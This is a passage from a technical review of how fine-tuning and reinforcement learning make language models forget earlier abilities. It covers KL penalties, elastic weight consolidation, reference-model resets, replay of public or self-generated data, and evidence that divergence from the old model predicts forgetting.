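The two-weight example shows why the inputs matter. The reference model is the starting point, (0, 0). The model outputs w₁ + w₂ on old inputs, where task A requires 0, and w₁ on new inputs, where task B requires 1. If we treat each output as the centre of a bell curve with variance 1, the KL divergence between two models is half the squared difference between their outputs.

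The penalty measured on old inputs is β × ½(w₁ + w₂)². This is the replay term from the previous section with β in place of λ, so training ends at (1, −1), which solves both tasks.

Measured on new inputs, the penalty is β × ½w₁², and the total loss is

½(w₁ − 1)² + β × ½w₁².

Its gradient is zero when w₁ = 1/(1 + β). The second weight appears in neither term, so it stays at 0.

| Inputs for the penalty | β | Final weights | Loss on old task A | Loss on new task B |
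|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| New inputs | 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| New inputs | 3 | (0.25, 0) | 0.031 | 0.281 |
| Old inputs | any above 0 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The penalty on new inputs creates a conflict between two compatible tasks. It opposes the change that task B requires and does not push the model to adjust w₂. Training without a penalty also passes through (0.5, 0) on its way to (1, 0), so stopping early would achieve as much here as the penalty does.

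A large language model uses many of the same weights and language patterns for old and new prompts, so a penalty on new prompts can preserve some behaviour on old ones, as Riemer and colleagues found. But this protection is limited. InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, had a KL penalty during RL, but according to Lambert, its developers still had to add a loss on pretraining text to repair lower scores on public language benchmarks, in effect combining the penalty with replay.

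A KL penalty on old inputs needs only the old prompts, since the reference model supplies the probabilities to match. This helps when a developer has kept users' questions but no good answers. However, the penalty preserves the reference model's mistakes along with its skills, whereas replaying correct answers can still fix those mistakes.

### Learning without Forgetting

Matching an earlier model's outputs is an older technique than today's language models. In 2016, Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem introduced *Learning without Forgetting* for image classifiers. Before each new task, the method freezes a copy of the current model to use as the reference. It then trains the model with two losses, both computed on the new images. One is for the new labels, and the other penalizes departures from the frozen copy's predictions about the old categories. The second loss is a cross-entropy with the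 old predictions as targets, which equals the forward KL divergence plus a constant.

Smith, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, tested this kind of penalty on a network that started with random weights and learned 100 categories of small images, ten at a time. After the last round, the network trained with plain fine-tuning classified 8.6% of all the test images correctly. Matching the old predictions raised this to 25.2% and prevented most of the measured forgetting, but training on all the data together reached 56.2%.

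### Small changes and elastic weight consolidation

Some methods penalise changes to the weights instead of the outputs. For small changes, the two kinds of penalty are closely related.

Let δ be the change in the weights since the reference. The forward divergence is the average, over the reference's answers, of the reference's log-probability minus the current model's. Expand the current model's log-probability around the reference weights:

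ln p(y; reference + δ) ≈ ln p(y; reference) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g holds the first derivatives of the log-probability and H the second derivatives. Averaged over the reference's answers, g is zero, because the probabilities must always add up to 1. For the same reason, the average of H is −F, where F is the average of the products gᵢgⱼ for every pair of weights. This leaves

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ = ½ Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ.

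F, the *Fisher information matrix*, measures how sensitive the outputs are to each combination of weight changes. The reverse divergence has the same approximation, so the two divergences are nearly equal for small weight changes.

In the yes-or-no example, the formula is accurate for a small change but too high for a large one. Let a single weight be the log-odds of "yes". At a probability of 0.5, F is 0.25. Raising the probability to 0.55 changes the log-odds by 0.20, and the formula gives 0.0050 nats, which is correct. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the log-odds by 2.20, and the formula gives 0.60 nats, while the true values are 0.51 for the forward KL and 0.37 for the reverse.

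The full matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, far too many to store for a large network. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), published in 2017, keeps only the diagonal. Smith and colleagues write its penalty as

Σⱼ Fⱼⱼ × (new weightⱼ − old weightⱼ)².

The program computes F on the old task's data at the end of the round. After that it needs only the old weights and one importance value, Fⱼⱼ, per weight, so the developer can delete the data. Setting every Fⱼⱼ to 1 gives ordinary *L2 regularisation* towards the old weights.

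Dropping the off-diagonal entries can discard the information that matters. In the two-weight example, the Fisher matrix on old inputs has 1 in all four places, and the full penalty is ½(w₁ + w₂)², so a change in w₂ can cancel a change in w₁ and keep the penalty at zero. The diagonal version is ½(w₁² + w₂²), which penalises both changes separately. With a strength of 1, training ends at (0.5, 0), the same poor compromise as with the penalty on new inputs, even though EWC used the old inputs.

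EWC also did badly in the experiment by Smith and colleagues, where on its own it reached 7.7% from random weights, slightly below plain fine-tuning. When they started from a pretrained model, however, penalising weight changes worked better than penalising changed predictions, and plain L2 regularisation beat EWC. Language models are also pretrained, so the poor results from random weights may not apply to them, although the models tested here were image classifiers.

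### The best policy under the penalty

The choice of reference model matters most over several rounds. For RL, we can work out its effect exactly, because the penalised objective has a simple best solution. Lambert gives the derivation. For one prompt, let p(y) be the current model's probability of answer y, q(y) the reference's probability, and r(y) the reward. The objective is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)].

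Taking out a factor of −β combines the two sums:

−β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / (q(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The expression q(y) exp(r(y)/β) does not add up to 1 over all answers, so we divide it by its total, Z. Call the result p*(y). The objective becomes

−β KL(p || p*) + β ln Z.

The model can't change Z, which depends only on the reference and the reward. It does best by bringing the divergence to zero, which means matching p*. The best policy (in RL, the model's distribution over answers) is therefore

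p*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Training should multiply the reference's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescale the results to sum to 1. The penalty therefore preserves the reference's relative odds between answers with equal rewards. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero.

Suppose the reference gives two answers equal probability, β is 1, and the reward is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. The best policy gives the first answer a probability of e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73, and its divergence from the reference is 0.11 nats.

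### Moving the reference after each round

A developer who takes each round's final model as the next round's reference applies this formula repeatedly. After the second round, the best policy is the initial model's probability multiplied by exp(r₁/β) and then by exp(r₂/β), so the exponents add. If the reward stays the same for T rounds,

policy after T rounds ∝ initial model × exp(T × reward/β).

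A single round with coefficient β/T would give the same result. Ackermann and colleagues derive this relation, as do Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. In the two-answer example, this relation gives the following results.

| Rounds | Probability of the first answer | KL from the previous round | KL from the initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – | 0 |
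| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The KL divergence between successive models shrinks while the divergence from the initialisation keeps growing. KL divergences do not add up like distances, and the three steps total 0.21 nats, less than half of the final divergence from the initialisation. A developer who monitors only the change since the last round could easily believe that the model had nearly stopped changing.

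### Keeping the initialisation as the reference

The best policy must score at least as well on the objective as the reference, so β × KL cannot exceed the gain in reward. If the reference stays at the initialisation and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's divergence from the initialisation after a round trained to the optimum is at most 1/β, however many rounds came before.

The disadvantage of using the initialisation as the reference is that the new objective contains nothing about what earlier rounds taught. Suppose the first round raises the first answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.73, and the second round rewards both answers equally. The best policy for the second round then gives the first answer a probability of 0.5 again, so the penalty undoes the first round's training. With the previous model as the reference, the probability stays at 0.73.

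The developer can keep the reference fixed and still protect the first round by continuing to train on that round's reward. Training on r₁ + r₂ gives a policy proportional to the initial model × exp((r₁ + r₂)/β), the same policy that moving the reference gives. Moving the reference therefore carries old rewards forward without computing them again, but it does not protect against a new reward that contradicts an old one. If the second round gave a reward of 1 to the second answer, the exponents would cancel and the probability would return to 0.5.

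These results assume that both rounds train on the same prompt. If the second round omits that prompt, neither the reward nor the penalty acts directly on the model's answer to it. The answer then depends on how updates made for other prompts affect it through the shared weights.

### Why a moving reference is more than a weaker penalty

The formula describes the best policy, but training may take a very long time to reach it. Huang and colleagues prove that this time can depend enormously on the reference model.

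They measure a model's *coverage* of the best answers by the average number of samples it needs to produce one. They construct a problem in which the initial model needs at most six samples. Simple RL with a fixed reference first makes the best answer exponentially rarer. The average reward still rises because other fairly good answers gain probability. Once the model has almost stopped producing the best answer, it has little signal to learn from, and training stalls for exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients.

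A fixed penalty can't prevent this collapse. To come within ε of the highest possible reward, β has to be about as small as ε, and a penalty that weak lets the model move far from the reference before pulling it back. If the reference moves, β can stay large. Each round then makes a small, easily learned improvement, and the improvements accumulate. This takes about β ln(2C)/ε rounds, where C is the initial number of samples per best answer. With β = 1, C = 6 and ε = 0.05, that is 50 rounds.

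The theorem requires the program to solve each round accurately, and the full guarantees for specific algorithms cover only a simplified model with frozen features. All the rounds also share one reward, so the theory explains why moving the reference can help a model learn a task but does not cover whether the model retains others.

Ackermann and colleagues compared resetting the reference model with weakening the KL penalty by training models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained the models on scores from one reward model and used a more accurate "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Resetting the reference every 200 steps raised the share of summaries that beat the human-written ones from 62.2% to 78.1% for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. Two of the other three models also improved, and the remaining one changed by no more than a percentage point. No fixed penalty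 weight β matched the resets, and neither did a schedule that lowered β to β/2, β/3 and so on, which suggests that resets do more than weaken the penalty.

They attribute the gain to flatter regions of the reward landscape, where small changes to the weights barely change the reward and the reward model is more accurate. But on a set of general instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed penalty for the smallest of three models and worse for the other two, by 0.5 and 3.6 points.

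### Resets in long RL runs

Ackermann and colleagues took the technique from ProRL, a method for very long RL runs that Nvidia researchers published in 2025. Huang and colleagues report that ProRL's developers reset the reference periodically because they found that the penalty towards a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss and slow learning.

Another Nvidia report, *Scaling Up RL* by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), describes such a run in detail. They began with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following. Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours. When scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained and cleared the optimiser's accumulated statistics.

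The first reset came after a sharp fall in the competitive programming score. The second run used the same settings as the first, and scores began rising again. Later runs added instruction-following data, penalised answers that failed to stop, sampled more answers per problem and allowed longer answers. By the end, average scores had improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

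We can't attribute these gains to the resets alone. Each reset changed the optimiser as well as the reference, and many came with other adjustments. Part of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, since the original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets. The penalty was also so weak, with β at 0.0001, that it barely constrains the best policy. If the resets helped, they probably did so by changing the course of training.

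*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes training that gradually moves a model's reasoning into another language, with a reset and a KL penalty in the late stages. Removing both reduced performance substantially, but the experiment did not remove them one at a time, so it also cannot separate the effect of the KL penalty from that of the reset.

The reference can also move continuously. Zhang and Ba use a moving average of the model's weights:

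reference ← η × reference + (1 − η) × current.

With η close to 1, the reference follows the model slowly. Under the Fisher approximation, this is stable only if the learning rate times β times the largest eigenvalue of F (the sensitivity of the outputs in the most sensitive direction) stays below 1 + η. Above this limit, each correction overshoots by more than the last. Together with a more precise estimate of the divergence, the moving average raised a small model's score on olympiad problems from 50.8% to 53.9%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that the model answers with a search engine, accuracy rose from 29.7% to 45.8%.

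All these scores are on the kinds of task used in training. They show that a moving reference can help a model learn, but not how well it preserves abilities outside the training data.

Some developers have dropped the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese model released in 2026, removed it to speed up RL. His group found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and set β to 0 in its final recipe for terminal agents. Automatic checks of correctness are harder to exploit than a learned reward, so the penalty is less needed for one of its two purposes, keeping the model from exploiting the reward. When Ackermann and colleagues replaced the judge in their mathematics experiment with such a check, the penalty lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

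According to Lambert, newer recipes instead limit how far the model moves from the version that generated the current batch of answers. This keeps individual updates stable but doesn't limit the total drift from the initial model, because that version also changes.

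## What can be replayed when the earlier data are not available?

Developers who fine-tune another organisation's model usually can't replay its training data, because most organisations that release a model's weights keep the data private. According to Riemer and colleagues, some of the data is proprietary, some is the valuable work of paid annotators, and publishing it may raise licensing or privacy problems. A developer can also lose the right to keep its own data from earlier rounds.

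There are three common substitutes.

| What to replay | What the developer needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Similar public text | A public collection that resembles the original data | The model learns the ways in which the two differ |
| Text generated by the old model | A frozen copy of the old model | The samples miss part of what the model can do |
| The old model's fresh answers to stored prompts | A frozen copy and the prompts | The answers repeat the old model's mistakes |

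Using a model's own output this way predates today's chatbots. Explosion's *Pseudo-rehearsal*, a guide for users of the language-processing library spaCy, recommended running the original model on raw text and mixing its labels into the new training data. The labels had to come from a frozen copy, because a model that trains on its own changing output can settle on a trivial solution. The guide also noted a flaw in the method, which was that the software trained the new model to be 100% confident in a label even if the original model was, for example, only 80% confident.

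### Why training on the old model's samples is a KL penalty

Replaying the old model's own text has the same aim as penalising the forward KL divergence from it. Marek, Cho and colleagues give the derivation in *Forgetting in Language Models*. For texts x sampled from the reference model,

KL(reference || current) = average of [ln reference(x) − ln current(x)].

The reference is frozen, so training cannot change the average of the first term. The second term, −ln current(x), is the ordinary next-token loss summed over the text. The two objectives therefore have the same gradient on average.

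In the earlier yes-or-no example, the reference gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and the current model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The current model's average loss on the reference's answers is 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 2.303 = 1.20 nats. Subtracting the constant, ln 2 = 0.69, leaves the forward divergence of 0.51 nats.

The gradient from a single sampled answer is much noisier than the average over many. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" with probability 0.5, and a single weight in the current model is the log-odds of "yes". If p is the current model's probability of "yes", the gradient of the next-token loss is p − 1 when the sampled answer is "yes" and p when it is "no". At the start of a round, the current model still equals the reference, so these gradients are −0.5 and +0.5. Each sampled answer therefore changes the weight even though there is nothing to correct, and the changes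 cancel only over many samples. The full KL divergence uses both of the reference model's probabilities, so its gradient is p − 0.5, which is zero at the start.

For longer texts, the program compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token at each position. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* that these token-level divergences add up to the divergence between the models over whole texts, if the texts are sampled from the old model. The texts are still random, but the target at each position no longer depends on which token the old model sampled there.

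Li and colleagues taught two tasks in turn to a 219-million-parameter model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The final average loss was 0.291 when they replayed the old model's answers as fixed targets, and 0.237 when they trained the model to match the old model's full probabilities on the same answers. Matching the probabilities also stopped the loss on the old task from rising on average.

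The equivalence holds only for unaltered samples. If the program favours likely tokens or discards low-scoring answers, next-token training moves the model towards that altered distribution. Training on public text moves the model towards the distribution that text came from.

Palma, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Replay*, consider image and biological models whose input does not distinguish old material from new. They prove that the best solution to the combined objective is a mixture of the old and new distributions, in proportion to their weights in the loss. With a replay weight of 1, half of the output would resemble the old data. Prompts usually tell a language model which task to do, so it does not have to mix the two.

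### Tests of self-generated text

Marek and colleagues trained their smallest model, which had 2 million parameters, to add three-digit numbers, reverse their digits, sort the digits and add modulo 1,000, in that order. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. Replaying these samples prevented any forgetting, whereas accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed without replay. This was an easy case because the samples looked exactly like the original training data.

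In a more realistic test, researchers pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Plain fine-tuning taught the model mathematics but raised its loss on web text. With LoRA, the model learned less and forgot more. It forgot least with a KL penalty on replayed text, weighted at 10, whether the text was real or self-generated. Using next-token loss on the replayed text instead was only slightly worse.

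Instruction-tuned models are harder to sample from because their developers often compute the training loss only on answers, so the models may never learn to write the prompts. Marek and colleagues avoided this problem with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by supplying only the start token, which marks the beginning of a document in pretraining. The model then produced text that resembled pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, an essay about Cinderella and Python code.

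They fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they compared the self-generated text with text from the open OLMo 3 corpus. A KL penalty with text from either source almost completely prevented forgetting. Using ordinary next-token loss on the OLMo text instead caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning.

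They suggest that the next-token loss made the OLMo text another new task, because it trained Llama to predict a corpus it had not learned before. The KL penalty on the same text only required Llama's predictions to stay as they were, which makes the penalty much less sensitive to the choice of text.

### When does public text work without a KL penalty?

Next-token training on public text sometimes backfires, but it can also reduce forgetting. Riemer and colleagues found that replaying passages from OpenWebText, a public web corpus, while fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 models reduced forgetting even without a KL penalty. Kotha and Liang also substituted public data for the earlier data in tests on 8-billion-parameter Llama models, where replay improved performance on the new task.

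The amount of training may explain part of the difference. Riemer and colleagues used 1,000 new examples per task, so replaying one passage per new example added only 1,000 passages. The Verilog dataset was about 200 times larger, so Llama probably had far more time to learn the peculiarities of the OLMo corpus. OpenWebText may also resemble Qwen's pretraining data more closely than the OLMo text resembles Llama's. Although neither experiment tests these explanations, they give a developer who has only public text a good reason to add the KL penalty.

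### Did the self-generated examples lack diversity?

Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying examples generated by the model itself, but found it difficult to make them diverse enough to reduce forgetting meaningfully. They give no procedure or scores for this attempt, so we can only compare the rest of their set-up with that of the Verilog experiment.

The sampling method is the most plausible cause. A model prompted with only the start token can produce any kind of document it saw in pretraining. If Riemer and colleagues instead asked their instruction-tuned models for examples, the models may have kept to a few topics. Their small datasets would have made this worse, because a thousand generated examples cover fewer kinds of text than a hundred thousand.

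Riemer and colleagues also tested for forgetting more broadly than the Verilog experiment, which used only knowledge and commonsense questions. Their six benchmarks included code generation and following precise instructions. Samples that resemble web pages could protect a model's knowledge but do little to preserve its behaviour as an assistant, and the Verilog experiment's tests would not have detected this.

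Noise may have added to the problem. Riemer and colleagues trained in batches of only eight examples. If they used next-token loss on the generated text, a batch that small would have given a noisy estimate of the KL gradient. This could explain why the examples helped so little, though not why they lacked diversity.

### Recovering instructions from a tuned model

Some instruction-tuned models can write varied prompts after all. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, used this ability to build a substitute for the unpublished instruction data of Llama-3-70B-Instruct:

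1. They gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. They repeated this to collect 100,000 instructions.
2. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote three answers to every instruction.
3. The same three models scored all nine answers, and Ding and Wang kept the one with the highest average.

The recovered instructions included many coding, mathematics and reasoning tasks. Ding and Wang then fine-tuned Llama on a mixture of 17% medical questions and 83% general data, a replay ratio of about 4.9.

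| General data in the mixture | Average on four general benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (original model, before fine-tuning) | 39.00 |
| Worst of eight public datasets | 35.91 |
| Best of eight public datasets | 38.81 |
| Recovered instructions, one answer from Llama | 38.81 |
| Recovered instructions, best of three answers from Llama | 39.06 |
| Recovered instructions, best of nine answers from three models | 39.21 |

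Llama's own unfiltered answers matched the best public dataset, so most of the benefit did not depend on help from stronger models. The choice of public dataset mattered more than any refinement, as the best and worst differed by 2.9 points. The comparison leaves out a run on medical data alone, so it doesn't show how much the model would have forgotten without replay. Differences of 0.2 points could also be due to chance.

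### Fresh answers to stored prompts

A developer who has kept some old prompts can use the old model to generate new answers and replay those. This may be better than replaying the original answers, even when those are available.

An early sign of this came from Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*. Their method needs only a few examples of each old task:

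1. The original base model sees two examples in its prompt and writes similar ones. The researchers used the base model because fine-tuning tends to weaken the ability to learn from examples in a prompt.
2. The latest fine-tuned model replaces the answers with its own.
3. A clustering program groups the results, and the developer keeps those nearest the centre of each group.

In one experiment, Llama-2-7B was trained on five language tasks in turn, and its answers were scored by their overlap with reference answers. Averaged over three task orders, the final score was 19.0 without replay and 50.3 with replay of 10% of the real data. Replaying the same number of synthetic examples instead gave 52.2, close to the 53.1 from training on all the tasks together. Rewriting the answers was important, but the clustering step was not. Replaying real prompts with the model's fresh answers also scored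 higher than replaying them with their original answers.

In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed this last idea by having the latest model answer prompts from all the earlier tasks after each round. They ranked the answers with a scoring rule, added the best ones to the next round's data, and trained with ordinary next-token loss. The model generates these answers only once per round, so they are on-policy when the round begins but become slightly outdated as the weights change.

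One version scores each answer with the task's own metric, which usually requires the correct answer. The other needs no correct answers and scores by the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability per token. Chen and colleagues tested both on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes meeting summaries, Python code and science questions. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a replay budget of 1%.

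| Method | Average score after the last round | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 55.0 | −13.9 |
| Replay of original answers | 62.6 | −4.3 |
| KL penalty towards a teacher copy | 61.2 | −1.0 |
| On-Policy Replay, task metric | 65.5 | −2.3 |
| On-Policy Replay, confidence | 65.1 | −2.1 |

Across three models, On-Policy Replay with the task metric reduced forgetting by 42–46% compared with replaying the original answers. The KL penalty reduced forgetting further, but the model then learned meeting summarisation poorly, scoring 27.8 compared with 63.8 for On-Policy Replay. With a replay budget of 10%, replaying the original answers gave a slightly higher final score than On-Policy Replay (66.1 against 65.9), although the model forgot more. On-Policy Replay is therefore most useful when the replay budget is small.

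Chen and colleagues argue that fresh answers help because the model already finds them likely, so training on them changes the weights little. To test this, they replayed the lowest-scoring answers instead of the highest. Forgetting rose from 0.65 to 3.47 points, compared with 1.37 when they replayed the original answers. They take this as support, since low-scoring answers should be less likely. But low-scoring answers are also more often wrong, and training on wrong answers would lower the scores under almost any theory. Comparing right and wrong answers that are equally likely would separate the two explanations.

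Confidence is an imperfect filter because fluent wrong answers can pass it. As a result, the confidence version scored 59.6 on one set of arithmetic problems, below both the task-metric version (67.7) and ordinary replay (65.0).

Fresh answers also protect only what the stored prompts cover. Li and colleagues prove that the average change across all old prompts is at most the change on the stored prompts plus a term that grows with the distance from the other prompts to the nearest stored one. Even good coverage may not preserve reasoning. When they applied their method to school mathematics, Qwen models kept the right answer format, but the method had mixed effects on accuracy in a 0.6-billion-parameter model and reduced it in a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

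To protect this ability, the developers of Jupiter-N included answers with written-out reasoning among the model outputs they replayed.

### Copying errors over many rounds

With self-generated replay, each model learns from its predecessor's output, so after several rounds the replay data come from a model that was itself trained on generated data. The previous model can't supply examples of an ability it has already lost. Li and colleagues show that a model's error is at most its predecessor's error plus the change in the latest round, so small errors can add up over successive rounds.

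Sampling alone can make a model's answer probabilities drift over successive rounds. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question half of the time. In each round, the current model generates 100 answers to that question for replay, and the next model matches their proportions exactly. The probability of "yes" then has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points after one round and about 24 after 25 rounds, and an answer missing from one round's sample never returns. Training each new model to match the previous model's full probabilities removes this sampling error, but not errors from imperfect training or missing prompts.

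Older tasks can also disappear from the mixture. Sun, Ho and Lee (2019, *LAMOL*) trained GPT-2 to generate examples of its earlier tasks from a special token. If the generated examples equal 1% of the new data, the first task makes up about 1% of the data in round two. The model then generates that task about 1% of the time, so its share in round three is only about 0.01%. Giving each task its own token solves this, because the program can request equal numbers of examples from every task. In a sequence of five tasks, with generated examples equal to 5% of the new data, the average score was 69.6 with a shared token and 71.5 with separate ones, compared with 74.5 for real examples.

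Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, tested a much longer sequence. They taught a model 100 sets of questions and answers in turn, without keeping any earlier examples. After plain sequential fine-tuning, it could answer 1.2% of all the questions. The best single safeguard raised this to 8.1%, and the best combination raised it to 34.9%. That combination used self-generated replay, a KL-style penalty on new inputs, a penalty on weight changes, and a new LoRA correction for each task that they merged into the model afterwards.

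This is a hard test because the model has to recall arbitrary facts exactly. The program generated only 300 replay sequences before each task. By the last round of the two larger datasets there were 9,900 earlier facts, so if each sequence held one fact, the replay could cover at most 3% of them. General skills should need less coverage, since many examples can exercise the same skill.

Training loss may not show the decline. *HERD* (2026) describes a self-distillation method whose teacher was a moving average of the model in training. The share of test answers that ran on until they hit the length limit rose from 1% after the first round to 21% after the fourth, 74% after the eighth and 94% after the twelfth. The loss stayed between 0.005 and 0.008 because the teacher drifted along with the model, a problem much like the one described in Explosion's guide. HERD's own method replays verified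 answers instead.

Research on *model collapse* studies a more extreme case, in which each new model trains on the output of earlier ones. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in a simplified statistical model, collapse is unavoidable if all the data are synthetic but avoidable if the synthetic share stays below a limit. In the experiments of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), small language models deteriorated when new synthetic data replaced the old data in each generation, but not when the synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data. In sequential fine-tuning, each model starts from the previous model's weights, so it may deteriorate more slowly than these experiments suggest.

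A developer can apply the same principle by keeping early replay data instead of regenerating it each round. Self-synthesized rehearsal creates the examples for each task once, soon after the model has learned it, and reuses them in every later round. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work that instead pairs each task's replayed examples with a snapshot of the model from the end of that task. Both options avoid making copies of copies, but they require storing more examples or more models.

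## Does divergence from the old model predict how much is forgotten?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its earlier version, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicts how much the model has forgotten about other tasks. If this holds in general, a developer can detect likely forgetting without keeping old data. Other researchers have confirmed parts of the result, but they disagree about how strong the relation is and what causes it.

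### RL forgot less than supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on three separate tasks: solving mathematics problems, answering chemistry questions and calling software tools. SFT and RL used the same prompts. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics answers and GPT-4o the chemistry answers, and they kept only the correct ones. For RL, they used GRPO without a KL penalty, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

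They measured forgetting on six benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (resisting popular misconceptions), IFEval (following precise instructions) and HumanEval (writing code).

A higher learning rate tends to increase both learning and forgetting, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on old tasks barely changed with RL but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the old ones. A robot-control model trained to pick up a can showed the same difference between RL and SFT when tested on opening and closing drawers.

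When the researchers repeated the SFT runs on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, these larger models started with higher scores but had the same trade-off.

### The search for a predictor

The researchers needed hundreds of runs to find out what determines forgetting. That would have taken too much compute with language models, so they built a small substitute task from images. A three-layer network is given a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so every even digit is a correct answer for a picture of a 4. As with most prompts to a language model, many different output distributions are equally correct.

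The network was pretrained on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned on digits alone and tested on how well it still recognised clothing. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any label with the same parity as the digit.

The table shows how well a quadratic curve fitted to each quantity explained forgetting. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

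| Change between the old and new model | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weights, squared changes scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm (the most the change can stretch an input) | 0.58 |
| Output probabilities, L2 distance | 0.56 |
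| Hidden activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Hidden activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |
| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |

The results for RL and both SFT labellings fell on the same forward-KL curve. The fit was weaker in the language models but still substantial (R² = 0.71). The gap between forward and reverse KL is too small to give much reason to prefer either.

The low score for Fisher-scaled weight changes is more surprising, because elastic weight consolidation penalises essentially this quantity and the researchers computed it using inputs from the old task. It approximates a KL divergence only when the weights change little, which may be why it predicted forgetting less well than the divergence itself.

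They also tested an earlier claim that RL protects old abilities by changing only a few weights. In their runs, this sparsity came from bfloat16, a compact number format that rounds away very small updates. Models trained in 32-bit precision performed equally well, but their weight changes were not sparse.

### Supervised training on the nearest correct answers

If divergence matters more than the choice of algorithm, SFT should also cause little forgetting when its labels are close to what the model already does. Suppose the old model answers a question with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only B and C are correct. The nearest distribution with no wrong answers removes A and rescales the rest, giving B 0.75 and C 0.25. Its reverse KL divergence from the old model is 0.92 nats. A dataset that always answers C pulls the model towards a distribution 2.30 nats away, although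 a grader would give both distributions full marks.

For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated this nearest distribution for every image and drew SFT labels from it. SFT on these "oracle" labels forgot less than RL and gave the best trade-off of any method. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched the RL network on both tasks. These experiments are stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the labels and forgetting changed as predicted.

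Always answering C when B is just as good is similar to a stylistic preference. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple linear classifier and shows that SFT can cause forgetting even when every training example is correct. This happens because the model also learns stylistic preferences specific to the new task, which can move the boundary between right and wrong answers on old inputs.

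### Why RL stays close to its starting point

RL differs from SFT in two main ways. It trains on answers sampled from the current model (on-policy), and it can also learn from wrong answers by making them less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the chemistry task to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
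|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Fixed dataset | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE samples answers from the current model and trains on the correct ones, while SimPO trains the model to prefer correct answers in a dataset over wrong ones. The two on-policy methods behaved alike and reached a given accuracy with much less divergence from the old model than SFT and SimPO did. SimPO behaved like SFT even though it used wrong answers, so on-policy sampling explained the difference in this experiment.

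The researchers support this with a theorem about policy gradient methods, the family of RL algorithms that includes GRPO. It treats each update as two operations:

1. Remove the wrong answers from the current model's distribution and rescale the rest. This gives the nearest distribution with perfect reward.
2. Move the model as close to that distribution as its design allows.

Repeating these operations leads to

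argmin KL(π || π₀), over all policies π that the model can represent and that always earn the reward,

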